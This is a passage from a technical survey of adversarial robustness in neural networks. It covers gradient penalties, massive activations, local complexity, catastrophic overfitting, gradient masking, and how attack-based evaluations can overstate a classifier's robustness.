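Patel and Montúfar prove that a small average gradient rules out adversarial examples when the network has only one input. If the margin at a point exceeds γ and the data have a probability density of at least p everywhere within ε of that point, then an average absolute slope of at most pγ over the data guarantees that no adversarial example exists within ε.

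The margin must fall by more than γ between the original point and an adversarial example, so the integral of the absolute slope over the interval between them must exceed γ. Since the data have density at least p throughout this interval, it alone contributes more than pγ to the average absolute slope, which contradicts the assumption.

With more inputs, the steep part of the path may occupy so little volume that it barely affects the average. Suppose the margin is 1 everywhere except in a small ball of radius s, where it drops steadily to −1 at the centre. The slope inside the ball is 2/s. With one input, the ball is an interval of length 2s, and slope times length is 4 for any s. With two inputs, the area is πs², so slope times area is 2πs, which shrinks to zero with s. With 784 inputs, the contribution shrinks like s⁷⁸³. So an adversarial example can lie close to an image even when the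 average gradient is almost zero.

The theorem would also be hard to apply to images because it requires the data to have some minimum density at every point around the image, and most small perturbations look like faint noise that real images almost never contain. The minimum density is then close to zero, and so is the average slope that the theorem allows.

### Very large activations

In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) repeated the training experiments with AutoAttack and proposed massive activations as a cause of region migration. Massive activations are a handful of hidden values that are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. They were already known in large language models, and Fahradyan and colleagues found them in image classifiers too, with values of around 15,000 in a ResNet18. These activations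 grew late in training as local complexity (measured with frames, as in the 2024 paper) fell and accuracy under attack rose.

A large activation can keep a unit far from its boundary. For example, a unit with weights 0.5 and 1 and a bias of −1 has a sum of −0.3 for the input (1, 0.2), and the distance to its boundary is 0.3/√1.25, or 0.27. If the first activation grows to 100, the sum becomes 49.2 and the distance becomes 44, so a small change to the input can no longer switch the unit.

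Fahradyan and colleagues extend this argument to a fully connected network with residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output. ReLU outputs are never negative, so a large positive value cannot shrink as it passes through these connections. A perturbation can grow by a factor of at most 1 + α per layer, where α is the largest operator norm of any weight matrix. If the positive value is large enough to outweigh that growth, no unit switches within a given ball around the input.

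The proof makes the strong assumptions that the same activation dominates in every layer and that every unit gives it enough weight. The conclusion concerns only the distance to the nearest region boundary, not the margin, so the decision boundary may still be close, as it may with Lee and colleagues' training method.

Fahradyan and colleagues tested the causal role of massive activations by setting the largest ones to zero in three trained transformers: a small image classifier (ViT Tiny) and two language models that predict the next character or word fragment. As a control, they set the same number of randomly chosen activations to zero. They measured consistency, the share of predictions that stay the same under attack, whether or not they are correct.

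| Model | Activations set to zero | Accuracy | Consistency | Local complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Tiny | none | 71.88% | 39.84% | 47.55 |
| ViT Tiny | largest 4 | 59.38% | 21.88% | 61.97 |
| ViT Tiny | random 4 | 71.72% | 38.75% | 47.20 |
| GPT (Shakespeare) | none | 63.48% | 59.38% | 11.65 |
| GPT (Shakespeare) | largest 4 | 25.98% | 1.95% | 43.09 |
| GPT (Shakespeare) | random 4 | 63.67% | 57.30% | 11.62 |
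| Pythia 160M | none | 41.21% | 6.64% | 2,483 |
| Pythia 160M | largest 6 | 21.09% | 0.98% | 3,256 |
| Pythia 160M | random 6 | 40.55% | 6.05% | 2,518 |

### Does lower density cause the robustness?

The table is good evidence that massive activations keep local complexity low in these models, but much weaker evidence that low local complexity makes them robust. Removing the largest activations also sharply reduced accuracy, by more than half in the GPT model. A model damaged this way probably has smaller margins, so an attacker could change its predictions more easily even if the density of boundaries had stayed the same. Measuring consistency does not solve this problem, because wrong predictions can have small margins too.

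The random control is also inconclusive, because most activations are tiny compared with the massive ones and setting a few to zero hardly changes the model. A more informative control would be to change something else in the network so that accuracy falls by the same amount, then compare consistency.

Local complexity rose by about 30% in both ViT Tiny and Pythia, but consistency fell by 45% in ViT Tiny and by 85% in Pythia.

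Transformers are not piecewise linear, which makes the table harder to interpret. Attention multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, and layer normalisation divides each representation by its standard deviation. Many transformers also use GELU, a smooth activation function. A unit's sum can keep its sign throughout the frame while the function curves considerably, so low local complexity does not mean the model is close to linear. Fahradyan and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem leaves out attention and normalisation.

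Another possible explanation is that layer normalisation makes local complexity and robustness change together, without either causing the other. If one of 100 values is 1,000 and the others are around 1, the standard deviation is about 100, so normalisation shrinks a change in any of the other values about a hundredfold. This would make the model less sensitive to perturbations and also shrink the frame, which lowers the count. Setting the massive activation to zero would reverse both effects.

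The experiments on piecewise linear networks avoid this complication but provide less direct evidence. In a residual MNIST network, setting the dominant activation to zero at the input to the last layer raised the number of regions on a slice from 3,083 to 4,558, but the experiment did not measure robustness. Without residual connections, massive activations appeared in the first layer and faded in later ones. Humayun and colleagues observed delayed robustness in fully connected networks without residual connections, so delayed robustness probably does not require massive activations that persist through every layer.

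### How large the perturbations were

AutoAttack makes the newer measurements more reliable than the PGD results, especially for images, where it includes Square Attack. Fahradyan and colleagues left Square Attack out for language models, so those results depend entirely on attacks that use gradients. The perturbations were also much smaller than in 2024:

| Data | 2024, PGD | 2026, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
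| MNIST | 0.03 to 0.20 | 0.03 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 to 0.20 | 0.0025 |
| Imagenette | 0.03 to 0.20 | 0.0025 |
| Shakespeare (changes to token embeddings) | 0.03 | 0.01 |

If both studies used the l-infinity norm, the 2026 CIFAR-10 perturbation of 0.0025 was a twelfth of the smallest one in 2024 and an eightieth of the largest. Ordinary image files could not store a change that small, because they record each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and 0.0025 is less than two-thirds of one step.

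The newer results support the original claim about timing. In several architectures, accuracy under a stronger attack rose late in training as local complexity fell, so the effect is not merely PGD failing to find adversarial examples. On MNIST, this support includes the smallest perturbation size used in 2024. On CIFAR-10, resistance to a perturbation of 0.0025 is not evidence of resistance to one of 0.03, and the claim that a ResNet18 becomes almost as accurate under attack as on clean images still depends on PGD.

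## Whether training for small gradients makes a network robust

Robust networks tend to have small gradients. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) compared published classifiers on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. The l1 norm of the loss gradient averaged 3,892 for an ordinary Swin-B, a type of vision transformer, and 37 for one with adversarial training. This correlation doesn't show that small gradients cause robustness. A more direct test is to train networks with a penalty on the gradient and see whether their accuracy under strong attacks rises.

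### Computing the penalty

A small perturbation δ changes the loss ℓ by about δ·∇ℓ(x). By Hölder's inequality, the largest such change over all perturbations of l-infinity size ε is ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁. To a first approximation, training on the worst perturbation of each image therefore amounts to minimising

ℓ(x) + λ‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁

with λ = ε. For other perturbation norms, the penalty uses the dual norm, and some versions square it. Unlike adversarial training, this method needs only the original images.

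Training also requires the derivative of the penalty with respect to the weights. Double backpropagation computes it exactly. One backward pass gives the gradient with respect to the input, and a second differentiates the norm of that gradient with respect to the weights. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, use a finite difference instead:

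‖∇ℓ(x)‖₂² ≈ ((ℓ(x + hd) − ℓ(x)) / h)²

Here d is a unit vector in the direction of the gradient and h is a small step. The method treats d as fixed, so two ordinary backward passes are enough. On CIFAR-10 networks, it was about 50% faster than double backpropagation.

Penalising the whole logit Jacobian takes more computation, because an exact method needs one backward pass per logit. Estimating the Frobenius norm with a random vector avoids this. If v has random entries of 1 or −1, the average of ‖Jᵀv‖₂² is ‖J‖_F². For example, if a network has one input and two logits with slopes 3 and 4, Jᵀv is ±7 or ±1, and the squares 49 and 1 average 25, which is 3² + 4². *ROAD* (2026), a paper on training image generators, uses this estimate. It also points out that penalising only the gradient of the average logit is not a substitute, because equal and opposite slopes cancel.

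A penalty on the loss gradient can also cause gradient masking, because large logits flatten the loss around correctly classified images. They make the loss steeper around misclassified images, so the penalty discourages large logits only while the network still makes mistakes. Networks trained with gradient penalties therefore need testing with strong attacks. Tsyganov and colleagues report that a Jacobian penalty improved accuracy under PGD and a single-step attack, but both attacks depend on gradients.

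### Early results with ReLU networks

Finlay and Oberman trained ReLU networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked 1,000 images with four methods, one of which uses no gradients. For each image, they kept the smallest successful perturbation. The table gives error rates under l-infinity perturbations.

| Training | Clean error | Error at 2/255 | Error at 8/255 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.4% | 70.8% | 98.9% | 2.1 hours |
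| Gradient penalty (λ = 1) | 9.0% | 18.5% | 58.7% | 5.2 hours |
| Adversarial training at 2/255 | 6.2% | 16.8% | 53.9% | 10.8 hours |
| Adversarial training at 8/255 | 16.3% | 22.9% | 46.0% | 12.1 hours |

The penalty made the network much more robust in about half the time that adversarial training took, but the network still failed on most images at 8/255. On ImageNet, the strongest penalty reduced the top-5 error at 2/255 from 90% to 53%, but the error at 8/255 was still 96%. The ImageNet penalty used the l2 norm, which suits l2 perturbations better than the ones tested here.

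Finlay and Oberman also derive a condition for robustness that includes the error of the linear prediction. Written for a margin m, it guarantees that no perturbation smaller than ε changes the class if

m(x) − ω(ε) ≥ ε‖∇m(x)‖_q

where ω(ε) is the largest amount by which the margin falls below its linear prediction within distance ε. For the one-input network g at x = 0, this error is zero up to ε = 0.5 and 2(ε − 0.5) beyond it. The condition then holds up to ε = 0.952, the true robust radius, whereas leaving out ω would give 10. Finlay and Oberman take the largest error over all inputs, not just near x, which lowers the guarantee for g to 0.476.

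An exact gradient penalty reduces ‖∇m‖ but does not act directly on ω. The finite-difference version also penalises changes of slope within distance h of the image. In these experiments h was 0.01, less than 1% of the 1.74 that an attacker can move a CIFAR-10 image by changing every value by 8/255.

### Smooth activations and ReLUs

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues obtained much better results on ImageNet with the l1 penalty and double backpropagation. Their main network, Swin-B, is not piecewise linear, since it uses attention and the smooth activation GELU. Under AutoAttack with l-infinity perturbations of 4/255, its robust accuracy was 51.58% with the penalty, 56.12% with adversarial training using three PGD steps, and zero with ordinary training. Clean accuracy was 77.78% with the penalty, 77.20% with adversarial training, and 84.19% with ordinary training.

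Training with the penalty took 63% as long per batch as adversarial training. Gradient masking is unlikely to explain the result, because AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which uses no gradients. Doubling the number of iterations in the other attacks raised their success rate by only 0.02 percentage points.

To test the role of smoothness, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues made versions of a ReLU ResNet-50 with GELU and SiLU, another smooth activation. They briefly fine-tuned all three networks, then trained each with the gradient penalty and with adversarial training. The table shows clean accuracy followed by accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255.

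| Activation | Gradient penalty | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% / 6.82% | 59.46% / 31.60% |
| GELU | 60.34% / 30.00% | 59.34% / 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% / 30.58% | 60.58% / 33.40% |

Changing the activation function changed robust accuracy by less than 2 percentage points with adversarial training, but by more than 23 points with the gradient penalty.

### Steep changes between training images

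A ReLU network can have zero slope at every training image and still change class nearby. Suppose the training set contains one image at x = 0 and another, from a different class, at x = 1. The straight line 1 − 2x classifies both correctly, with a slope of −2 at each. The ReLU network

1 − 20·max(0, x − 0.45) + 20·max(0, x − 0.55)

has the same values at both images, but its slope there is zero because it falls only between 0.45 and 0.55. A gradient penalty therefore favours this network over the line, although both change class at 0.5. Moving the two switching points to 0.05 and 0.15 reduces the robust radius at x = 0 from 0.5 to 0.1, and the penalty is still zero.

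When a ReLU is off at a training image, the slope there does not depend on that unit's weights, so the penalty at that image does not help gradient descent adjust where the unit switches on. Croce and colleagues train for larger linear regions, which acts directly on the switching points.

Smooth activations let a gradient penalty affect nearby units too. Softplus, ln(1 + e^(αz))/α, is a rounded ReLU with a bend that sharpens as α increases. If softplus with α = 10 replaces the ReLUs that switch at 0.05 and 0.15, the slope at x = 0 becomes −3.9, so the penalty acts on both units. With α = 200, the slope is only −0.0009. Smoothness therefore helps only if the bend is wide enough to reach the training image.

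The ReLU version of ResNet-50 failed to learn the task under the penalty, as its clean accuracy fell to 17%, so the experiment does not show that it had steep changes hidden between the training images. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute the failure to the penalty not being differentiable, which means gradient descent may not reduce it. They found that smooth networks also failed with a non-adaptive optimiser or too high a learning rate, so a different training recipe might help ReLU networks. Finlay and Oberman's ReLU networks did learn their task when trained with finite differences on the smaller CIFAR-10 images.

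Other work has found similar difficulties with ReLUs. *Shortcut Invariance* (2025) penalizes the curvature of the logits, which would be zero almost everywhere in a ReLU network, so it uses GELU instead. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) derives bounds suggesting that the loss surface is rougher when adversarial training uses non-smooth activations.

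However, an activation can be too smooth. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, varied how sharply the activation bends in adversarially trained networks. Robust accuracy was highest when the maximum second derivative was between 4 and 10. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, robust accuracy was 51.4% with ReLU, whose second derivative is effectively infinite at zero; 51.7% with GELU, whose maximum is about 0.8; and 54.8% with the best activation tested, whose maximum was 7.

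Yu and colleagues explain this by how sharply the loss curves as the weights change, not as the input changes, so their result does not test whether smooth activations prevent steep changes between images. They also trained each setting only once. The activation's maximum second derivative depends on how the weights are scaled, because a softplus with any α is equivalent to one with α = 1 if the input weights are multiplied by α and the output weights are divided by α. Changing α therefore does not change which functions the network can represent, so its effect must come from how training sets the weights.

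### Penalising departures from linearity

Instead of penalising the slope only at the image, Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, also penalise the largest error of the linear prediction anywhere in the ball of allowed perturbations:

γ(ε, x) = max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ·∇ℓ(x)|

A perturbation δ can change the loss by at most |δ·∇ℓ(x)| + γ(ε, x), and their method penalises both terms.

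For the margin of g at x = 0 with ε = 1, γ is 1, because the linear prediction at x = 1 is 0.9 and the true value is −0.1. This penalty therefore responds to the steep unit, which a gradient penalty at x = 0 does not affect. But it also penalises harmless bends. For the network h, which never changes class, γ is 1.4.

Finding the largest error requires a search, which can fail in a piecewise linear network because the error and its gradient are both zero throughout the image's own linear region. For g, a gradient search that starts at a random point between −1 and 1 makes progress only if it starts to the right of 0.5, which happens with probability one quarter. Qin and colleagues use softplus because their method requires a smooth loss.

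On the first 1,000 ImageNet test images, a 152-layer residual network trained this way had a robust accuracy of 47.0% at 4/255, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training. Training took 7 hours instead of 36, because the search needed two steps per batch instead of 30. At 16/255, both methods gave about 6%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, accuracy under the strongest attack was 52.8%, compared with 49.8% for adversarial training with the same architecture and activation. These comparisons used gradient-based attacks and predate AutoAttack, so the true robust accuracies may be lower.

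### Catastrophic overfitting

Adversarial training can make a network much less linear if the training attack is too weak. Qin and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with different numbers of PGD steps. Networks trained with one or two steps had a γ of around 10 (higher means less linear) and 0% accuracy under a strong attack, while those trained with four or more had a γ of around 0.1 and about 46% accuracy.

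The single-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), moves the input by ε·sign(∇ℓ(x)). It finds the worst perturbation if the loss is linear throughout the ball. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) trained a ResNet-18 with FGSM on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD suddenly fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Researchers call this collapse catastrophic overfitting.

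The earlier one-input network v, which changes class only between 0.375 and 0.425, shows how both can happen. With a slope of −0.01 added, FGSM with ε = 1 jumps from x = 0 to x = 1, which has the same class. PGD with steps of 0.1 moves in the same direction and finds an adversarial example at x = 0.4.

Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, found a similar pattern in an image classifier trained at 8/255. After the collapse, its accuracy under FGSM was high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255. They call this epsilon overfitting, because the network resists perturbations of some sizes but not others.

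Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured local linearity by the cosine between the loss gradients at an image and at a random point in the ball around it. The cosine is 1 if the loss is linear, and it fell sharply during the collapse. Their method, GradAlign, adds a term that keeps the cosine high. This prevented the collapse and brought FGSM training close to training with ten PGD steps. They also found the problem in a network with a single convolutional layer, where even one filter could make the function highly non-linear near an image. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) proposes penalising the error of the linear prediction instead.

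Another common remedy is to start FGSM from a random point. Andriushchenko and Flammarion argue that this helps mainly by shortening the perturbation, which makes the linear prediction more accurate. With ε = 8/255 and training stopped before the collapse, a random start raised PGD accuracy from 36.4% to 45.6%. Reducing the step to 7/255 without randomness gave 45.4%. The random start with its recommended step size still led to 0% accuracy at ε = 10/255.

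The training loss is a poor warning sign of the collapse. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, found that between two checkpoints saved 100 batches apart, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Pan then moved the weights gradually from a running average, which was still robust, to their collapsed values. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, but PGD accuracy fell by between 69% and 77%. Accuracy under a three-step PGD attack with small steps rose to 86% in the collapsed network, a clear case of gradient masking.

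Changes in the gradient's direction can give an earlier warning. Teymourian and colleagues compare the input gradients before and after the attack step. Training already computes both. In one run, the cosine between them began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged. Their training method, SORA, uses a similar comparison to adjust the size of the attack step.

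The size of the gradient may also be informative. Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, found that the gradient norm rose as the collapse began in l-infinity training, whereas l2 training showed neither a rise nor a collapse. They attribute the collapse to gradients concentrated in a few pixels combined with l-infinity perturbations. But their l2 perturbations were only 0.125 long, about a fourteenth of the l2 length of the l-infinity ones, which could also explain the result.

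### Using a robustness measure as a training target

Training for small gradients can make a network robust, but the experiments do not show that small gradients at the images are enough. In Swin-B, the penalty reduced the average l2 norm of the loss gradient from 28.7 to 0.31 and the average curvature of the loss from roughly a million to 0.79, so it changed more than the gradient's size. In another experiment, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained the gradient to follow the edges in each image without penalising its size. Robust accuracy was 35%, although this training may also have made the gradients smaller.

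The gradient norm may no longer rank networks correctly by robustness once training has reduced it. Swin-B had an average gradient norm of 0.31 with either the gradient penalty or adversarial training, but its robust accuracy was about 4.5 percentage points higher with adversarial training. Along the path from an original image to an adversarial example, the gradient grew faster in the network trained with the penalty. The penalty had applied only to the gradient at the original images, whereas adversarial training had used perturbed copies.

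Very small gradients can even be a sign of gradient masking. In an ordinary ResNet-50, the few images that withstood ten-step PGD had an average loss-gradient norm of 0.030, compared with 3,021 for the others. AutoAttack made the network misclassify all the images that had withstood PGD.

Pan found that a penalty can also cause masking if it depends on the training attack. The method penalises the difference between the logits for the clean image and its adversarial version. In one variant, Pan measured the difference from the attack's random starting point instead of the clean image. The penalty then flattened the loss in the direction the attack used, and the network lost its robustness.

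Adversarial training can also reduce the Jacobian norm far more than it reduces the network's response to larger perturbations. In *How Local Is Local Enough?*, Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026) measured how far an image can move in a random direction before the Jacobian's prediction is off by more than 10%. They studied image encoders, which turn an image into a list of features. For ResNet-50 encoders with adversarial training, the median distance was only 0.20 to 0.23 gray levels, where one gray level is 1/255 of the pixel range. The distance was similar without adversarial training.

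The strongest adversarial training reduced the squared change predicted by the Jacobian by a factor of about 1,700, and so reduced the Frobenius norm by a factor of 41. At 37 gray levels, however, the squared change in the features was 658 times the prediction, so they moved about 26 times as far as predicted. For the encoder without adversarial training, the squared change was never more than 2.6 times the prediction. From these medians, we can roughly estimate that adversarial training reduced the movement of the features at 37 gray levels by a factor of at most 2.6, rather than the 41 predicted by the Jacobian.

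## How the estimates compare with attacks and exact verification

Adversarial training can shrink a network's Jacobian norm far more than its response to larger perturbations, so an easily computed measure needs checking against actual robustness. Because nobody knows the robust radii of a large network, researchers usually compare the measure with the results of an attack. The outcome then depends on the design of the comparison and the strength of the attack.

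### What a fair comparison needs

The measure and the attack must use the same inputs, norm and perturbation size. The measure should account for the margin, because otherwise rescaling the logits changes the measure without changing any input's robustness radius. The networks should vary in size, architecture and training method. If a study compares only one ordinary network with one adversarially trained network, any quantity that adversarial training reduces will look like a good measure of robustness.

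A measure may rank networks correctly, rank the inputs to one network correctly, or predict the robust radius itself, and each of these needs its own test. Suppose the robust radii on two images are 1 and 3 for network A and 2 and 4 for network B. Estimates of 3 and 1 for A and 4 and 2 for B give the correct average for each network but rank the two images in the wrong order. Estimates of 10 and 30 for A and 20 and 40 for B rank the networks and images correctly but are ten times too large.

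Robust accuracy at a single ε provides a simple test of estimated distances. If the estimates are accurate, the share of images that the network classifies correctly and whose estimated distance exceeds ε should equal the robust accuracy. For example, if two correctly classified images have true radii of 0.5 and 2, the robust accuracy at ε = 1 is 50%. Estimates of 5 and 20 have a perfect rank correlation with these radii but predict a robust accuracy of 100%. Repeating the test at several values of ε checks the estimates across a range of distances.

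### Certified slopes and attack failure rates

Xu and Sivaranjani compared their certified bounds on the slope with how often PGD attacks succeed. They used the MNIST network trained with a Jacobian penalty and an otherwise identical network trained without it, both at least 98% accurate. For eight l2 radii from 1/256 to 1/2, they bounded the slope around 20 randomly sampled inputs and measured how often PGD fooled each network on the test set. At every radius, the network trained with the penalty had a smaller average bound and PGD fooled it less often. They conclude that the bounds closely align with robustness.

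This is weak evidence, because an uninformative measure would rank two networks correctly half the time. The eight radii are also not independent tests, because a larger ball contains every slope and adversarial example in the smaller ones, so the true Lipschitz constant and the true failure rate both rise with the radius for any network. The training penalty acted directly on the Jacobian, which made smaller slopes likely. The comparison also did not divide the slopes by the margins, and it measured slopes on 20 inputs but failure rates on the whole test set.

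Khan and colleagues found that reducing slope can appear to help against one attack but not another. They added a little random noise to images and penalised networks for moving the images' features too far. They classified each image by the nearest of several learned example images, called prototypes. On MNIST, the penalty raised the average l2 distance at which the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded from 1.57 to 2.93. On CIFAR-10, the penalty improved accuracy under PGD, but the average Carlini–Wagner distance was 0.194 with and without it.

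Both CIFAR-10 results can be correct because PGD used l-infinity perturbations and the Carlini–Wagner attack used l2. An average distance also depends on every image, whereas robust accuracy changes only when an image's radius crosses ε. A study that reports one attack at one perturbation size could therefore find that smaller slopes help or that they make no difference, depending on the attack.

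### Choosing an architecture by its Jacobian

Hosseini, Yang and Xie (2020), in *DSRNA*, used a Jacobian norm to design networks. Their search starts with a large network that contains many candidate operations, such as different convolutions, and multiplies the output of each operation by an adjustable weight. At the end, the operations with the largest weights form the final architecture. The search looks for weights that give a low loss on validation images and a low value of

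(1/K) Σₖ ‖Jₖ‖_q

where Jₖ is the row of the Jacobian for output k and K is the number of outputs. By Hölder's inequality, ‖Jₖ‖_q times the size of the perturbation bounds the change in output k, as long as the network is linear. A slower version of the search maximises a certified bound instead.

The table compares both versions with three earlier searches for robust architectures. It gives accuracy, in percent, under PGD with 100 steps.

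| Search method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| RobNet-large | 49.24 | 37.14 | 87.28 |
| SDARTS-ADV | 56.77 | 46.54 | 97.31 |
| PC-DARTS-ADV | 56.83 | 46.59 | 97.33 |
| DSRNA with certified bound | 59.93 | 45.39 | 97.34 |
| DSRNA with Jacobian norm | 59.47 | 43.79 | 96.82 |

The Jacobian version did better than all three earlier methods on CIFAR-10 but worse than two of them on ImageNet and MNIST. For ImageNet, Hosseini and colleagues reused the building block they had found on CIFAR-10, so its advantage did not carry over. The certified-bound version was slightly more robust on all three datasets, but its search took at least four times as long.

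The CIFAR-10 results of Hosseini and colleagues need checking with AutoAttack, which they did not use. The Jacobian version had 97.5% clean accuracy and 59.5% accuracy under PGD at 8/255. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) tested 25 CIFAR-10 models at the same perturbation size, and none with clean accuracy above 92% kept more than 11.5% under PGD. The certified radii are firmer evidence because they do not depend on an attack. On CIFAR-10, the average certified l-infinity radius was 0.0048 for the Jacobian version and 0.0040 for the best earlier method, both less than a sixth of the perturbation size in the PGD test.

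A search like this tests only the architecture it selects. Checking whether the Jacobian norm ranks architectures correctly also requires knowing how robust the rejected ones are. *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (2023) reports this for every architecture in a set called NAS-Bench-201. Each architecture repeats a small block with six connections, and each connection performs one of five operations. This gives 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations but only 6,466 distinct architectures. The paper's dataset contains the accuracy of all 6,466 networks under several attacks and on corrupted images, and robustness depended strongly on the architecture.

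*An Evaluation of Zero-Cost Proxies* (2023) uses this dataset to study quantities that might predict a network's performance with little computation, including the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian and the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which measures curvature. The attacks include FGSM, PGD and Square Attack. Because the dataset covers every architecture, nobody can bias the result by choosing favourable ones. But the study tests only how well a measure ranks networks, and a measure that ranks these architectures well might not do so for networks trained with different methods.

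### Gradient norms across 25 models

Gomes tested a more varied group: ordinary networks, networks trained with Jacobian penalties or several kinds of adversarial training, and published defences. For each, Gomes measured the average l2 norm of the loss gradient on CIFAR-10 test images and the accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. Gomes does not report the correlation between the two, but the rank correlation calculated from the published figures is −0.91, so models with smaller gradients were generally more robust.

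Most of this correlation comes from the difference between models with almost no robustness and models with a lot. Among the seven models with an AutoAttack accuracy above 50%, the rank correlation is only −0.36. Sampling error may explain part of the drop. The accuracies come in steps of half a percentage point, which suggests about 200 test images and a standard error of about 3.5 points, and the seven models differ by only 7 points. Some of the other mismatches are too large for this explanation:

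| Model | Gradient norm | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18, 20 epochs | 0.2544 | 81.5% | 0.0% |
| Jacobian penalty, strongest setting | 0.0246 | 63.5% | 10.0% |
| FGSM training at 8/255 | 0.0236 | 67.0% | 26.0% |
| PGD training at 16/255 | 0.0083 | 53.5% | 33.0% |
| Most robust published defence | 0.0085 | 88.0% | 61.5% |

The last two models have almost the same gradient norm, but one has nearly twice the robust accuracy of the other. The network trained with PGD at 16/255 misclassifies 46.5% of unperturbed images, none of which can count towards robust accuracy. The gradient norm does not reflect these errors. The Jacobian penalty and FGSM training also produced similar gradient norms but very different robust accuracies, which fits the earlier evidence that a measure becomes less informative once training has reduced it directly.

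On training images, the gradient norm can rank networks in the wrong order. The ordinary ResNet-18 in the table had an average gradient norm of 0.0001 on its training images, compared with 0.0039 for the network with FGSM training. The ordinary network would be 39 times as robust by this measure, but its AutoAttack accuracy on training images was 0%, compared with 62.5% for the FGSM-trained network. The ordinary network classified all of these images correctly, and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is small when the probability of the correct class is close to 1. The strong correlation on test images may therefore depend on the images that the ordinary networks are unsure about or get wrong. Dividing a margin by the gradient norm of a logit difference would avoid this problem.

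### How far attacks overstate robustness

These comparisons treat accuracy under attack as true robust accuracy, but it is only an upper bound and can be much too high. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published defences that don't use randomness, and Khan and colleagues summarise the results. Robust accuracy was lower than originally reported for all but one defence. It fell by more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them and by more than 30 points for eight. An estimate that agreed well with the original figures would have had similar errors.

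AutoAttack can also miss many adversarial examples. The "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" defence makes several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions. It attaches a classifier to each of several hidden layers and combines their scores with CrossMax, which rescales the scores and then takes roughly the third-highest for each class instead of the average. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* tested it on 100 images per dataset with l-infinity perturbations of 8/255. Each PGD row in the table adds a change to the attack in the row above.

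| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Computed on a copy that averages scores instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The standard attacks failed because the loss surface had many sharp spikes, which are visible in a plot. Most of them disappeared when the evaluators used the same random noise every time. The stronger attack used only existing techniques, but the evaluators had to choose them for this particular defence. The defence's gradients also resembled recognisable objects, which many researchers had taken as a sign of robustness.

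Mistakes in an attack can make a network look less or more robust than it is. An earlier version of the same evaluation contained a bug that allowed perturbations ten times too large, so it understated the defence's robustness. In preliminary experiments, Khan and colleagues included their training penalty in the loss that the attack maximised, which weakened the attack and made the network look more robust. Oversized perturbations are easy to detect because a separate program can check the size of every adversarial example and the class the network gives it, but there is no similar check for an attack that finds nothing.

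### When the estimate and the attack are wrong together

A gradient-based estimate and a gradient-based attack use the same information, so one is not always an independent check on the other. *Busting the Paper Ballot* describes networks that decide whether a voter has marked a bubble on a ballot. They were trained normally, without any defence. For a 20-layer residual network, the loss gradient was exactly zero at the first PGD step on all 1,000 clearly marked or clearly blank bubbles tested, so PGD could not change any of them. An estimate based on the norm of the loss gradient would also be zero, which would indicate perfect robustness.

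Rounding causes the zeros. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to a logit is the predicted probability minus 1 for the correct class, and the predicted probability for the other class. In 32-bit arithmetic, the first rounds to zero when the logit gap exceeds about 17, and the second when it exceeds about 104. To avoid this, the attacks used a difference of logits as the loss instead. AutoAttack's ratio of logit differences had to be modified first, because it uses the third-highest logit and this task has only two classes.

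Such a failure can produce a perfect correlation that doesn't reflect any difference in robustness. Suppose we make ten copies of a network and multiply the logits of each copy by a larger constant than the last. As the constant grows, the loss gradient at correctly classified images shrinks and rounds to zero for more of them, so PGD fails more often. Across the ten copies, a smaller gradient norm goes with a higher accuracy under PGD, although all ten have the same robust radii.

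The linearised distance avoids this problem because it uses logits, but hidden units can make the logits themselves flat. This happens in the one-input network g at x = −12, where the linearised distance is infinite.

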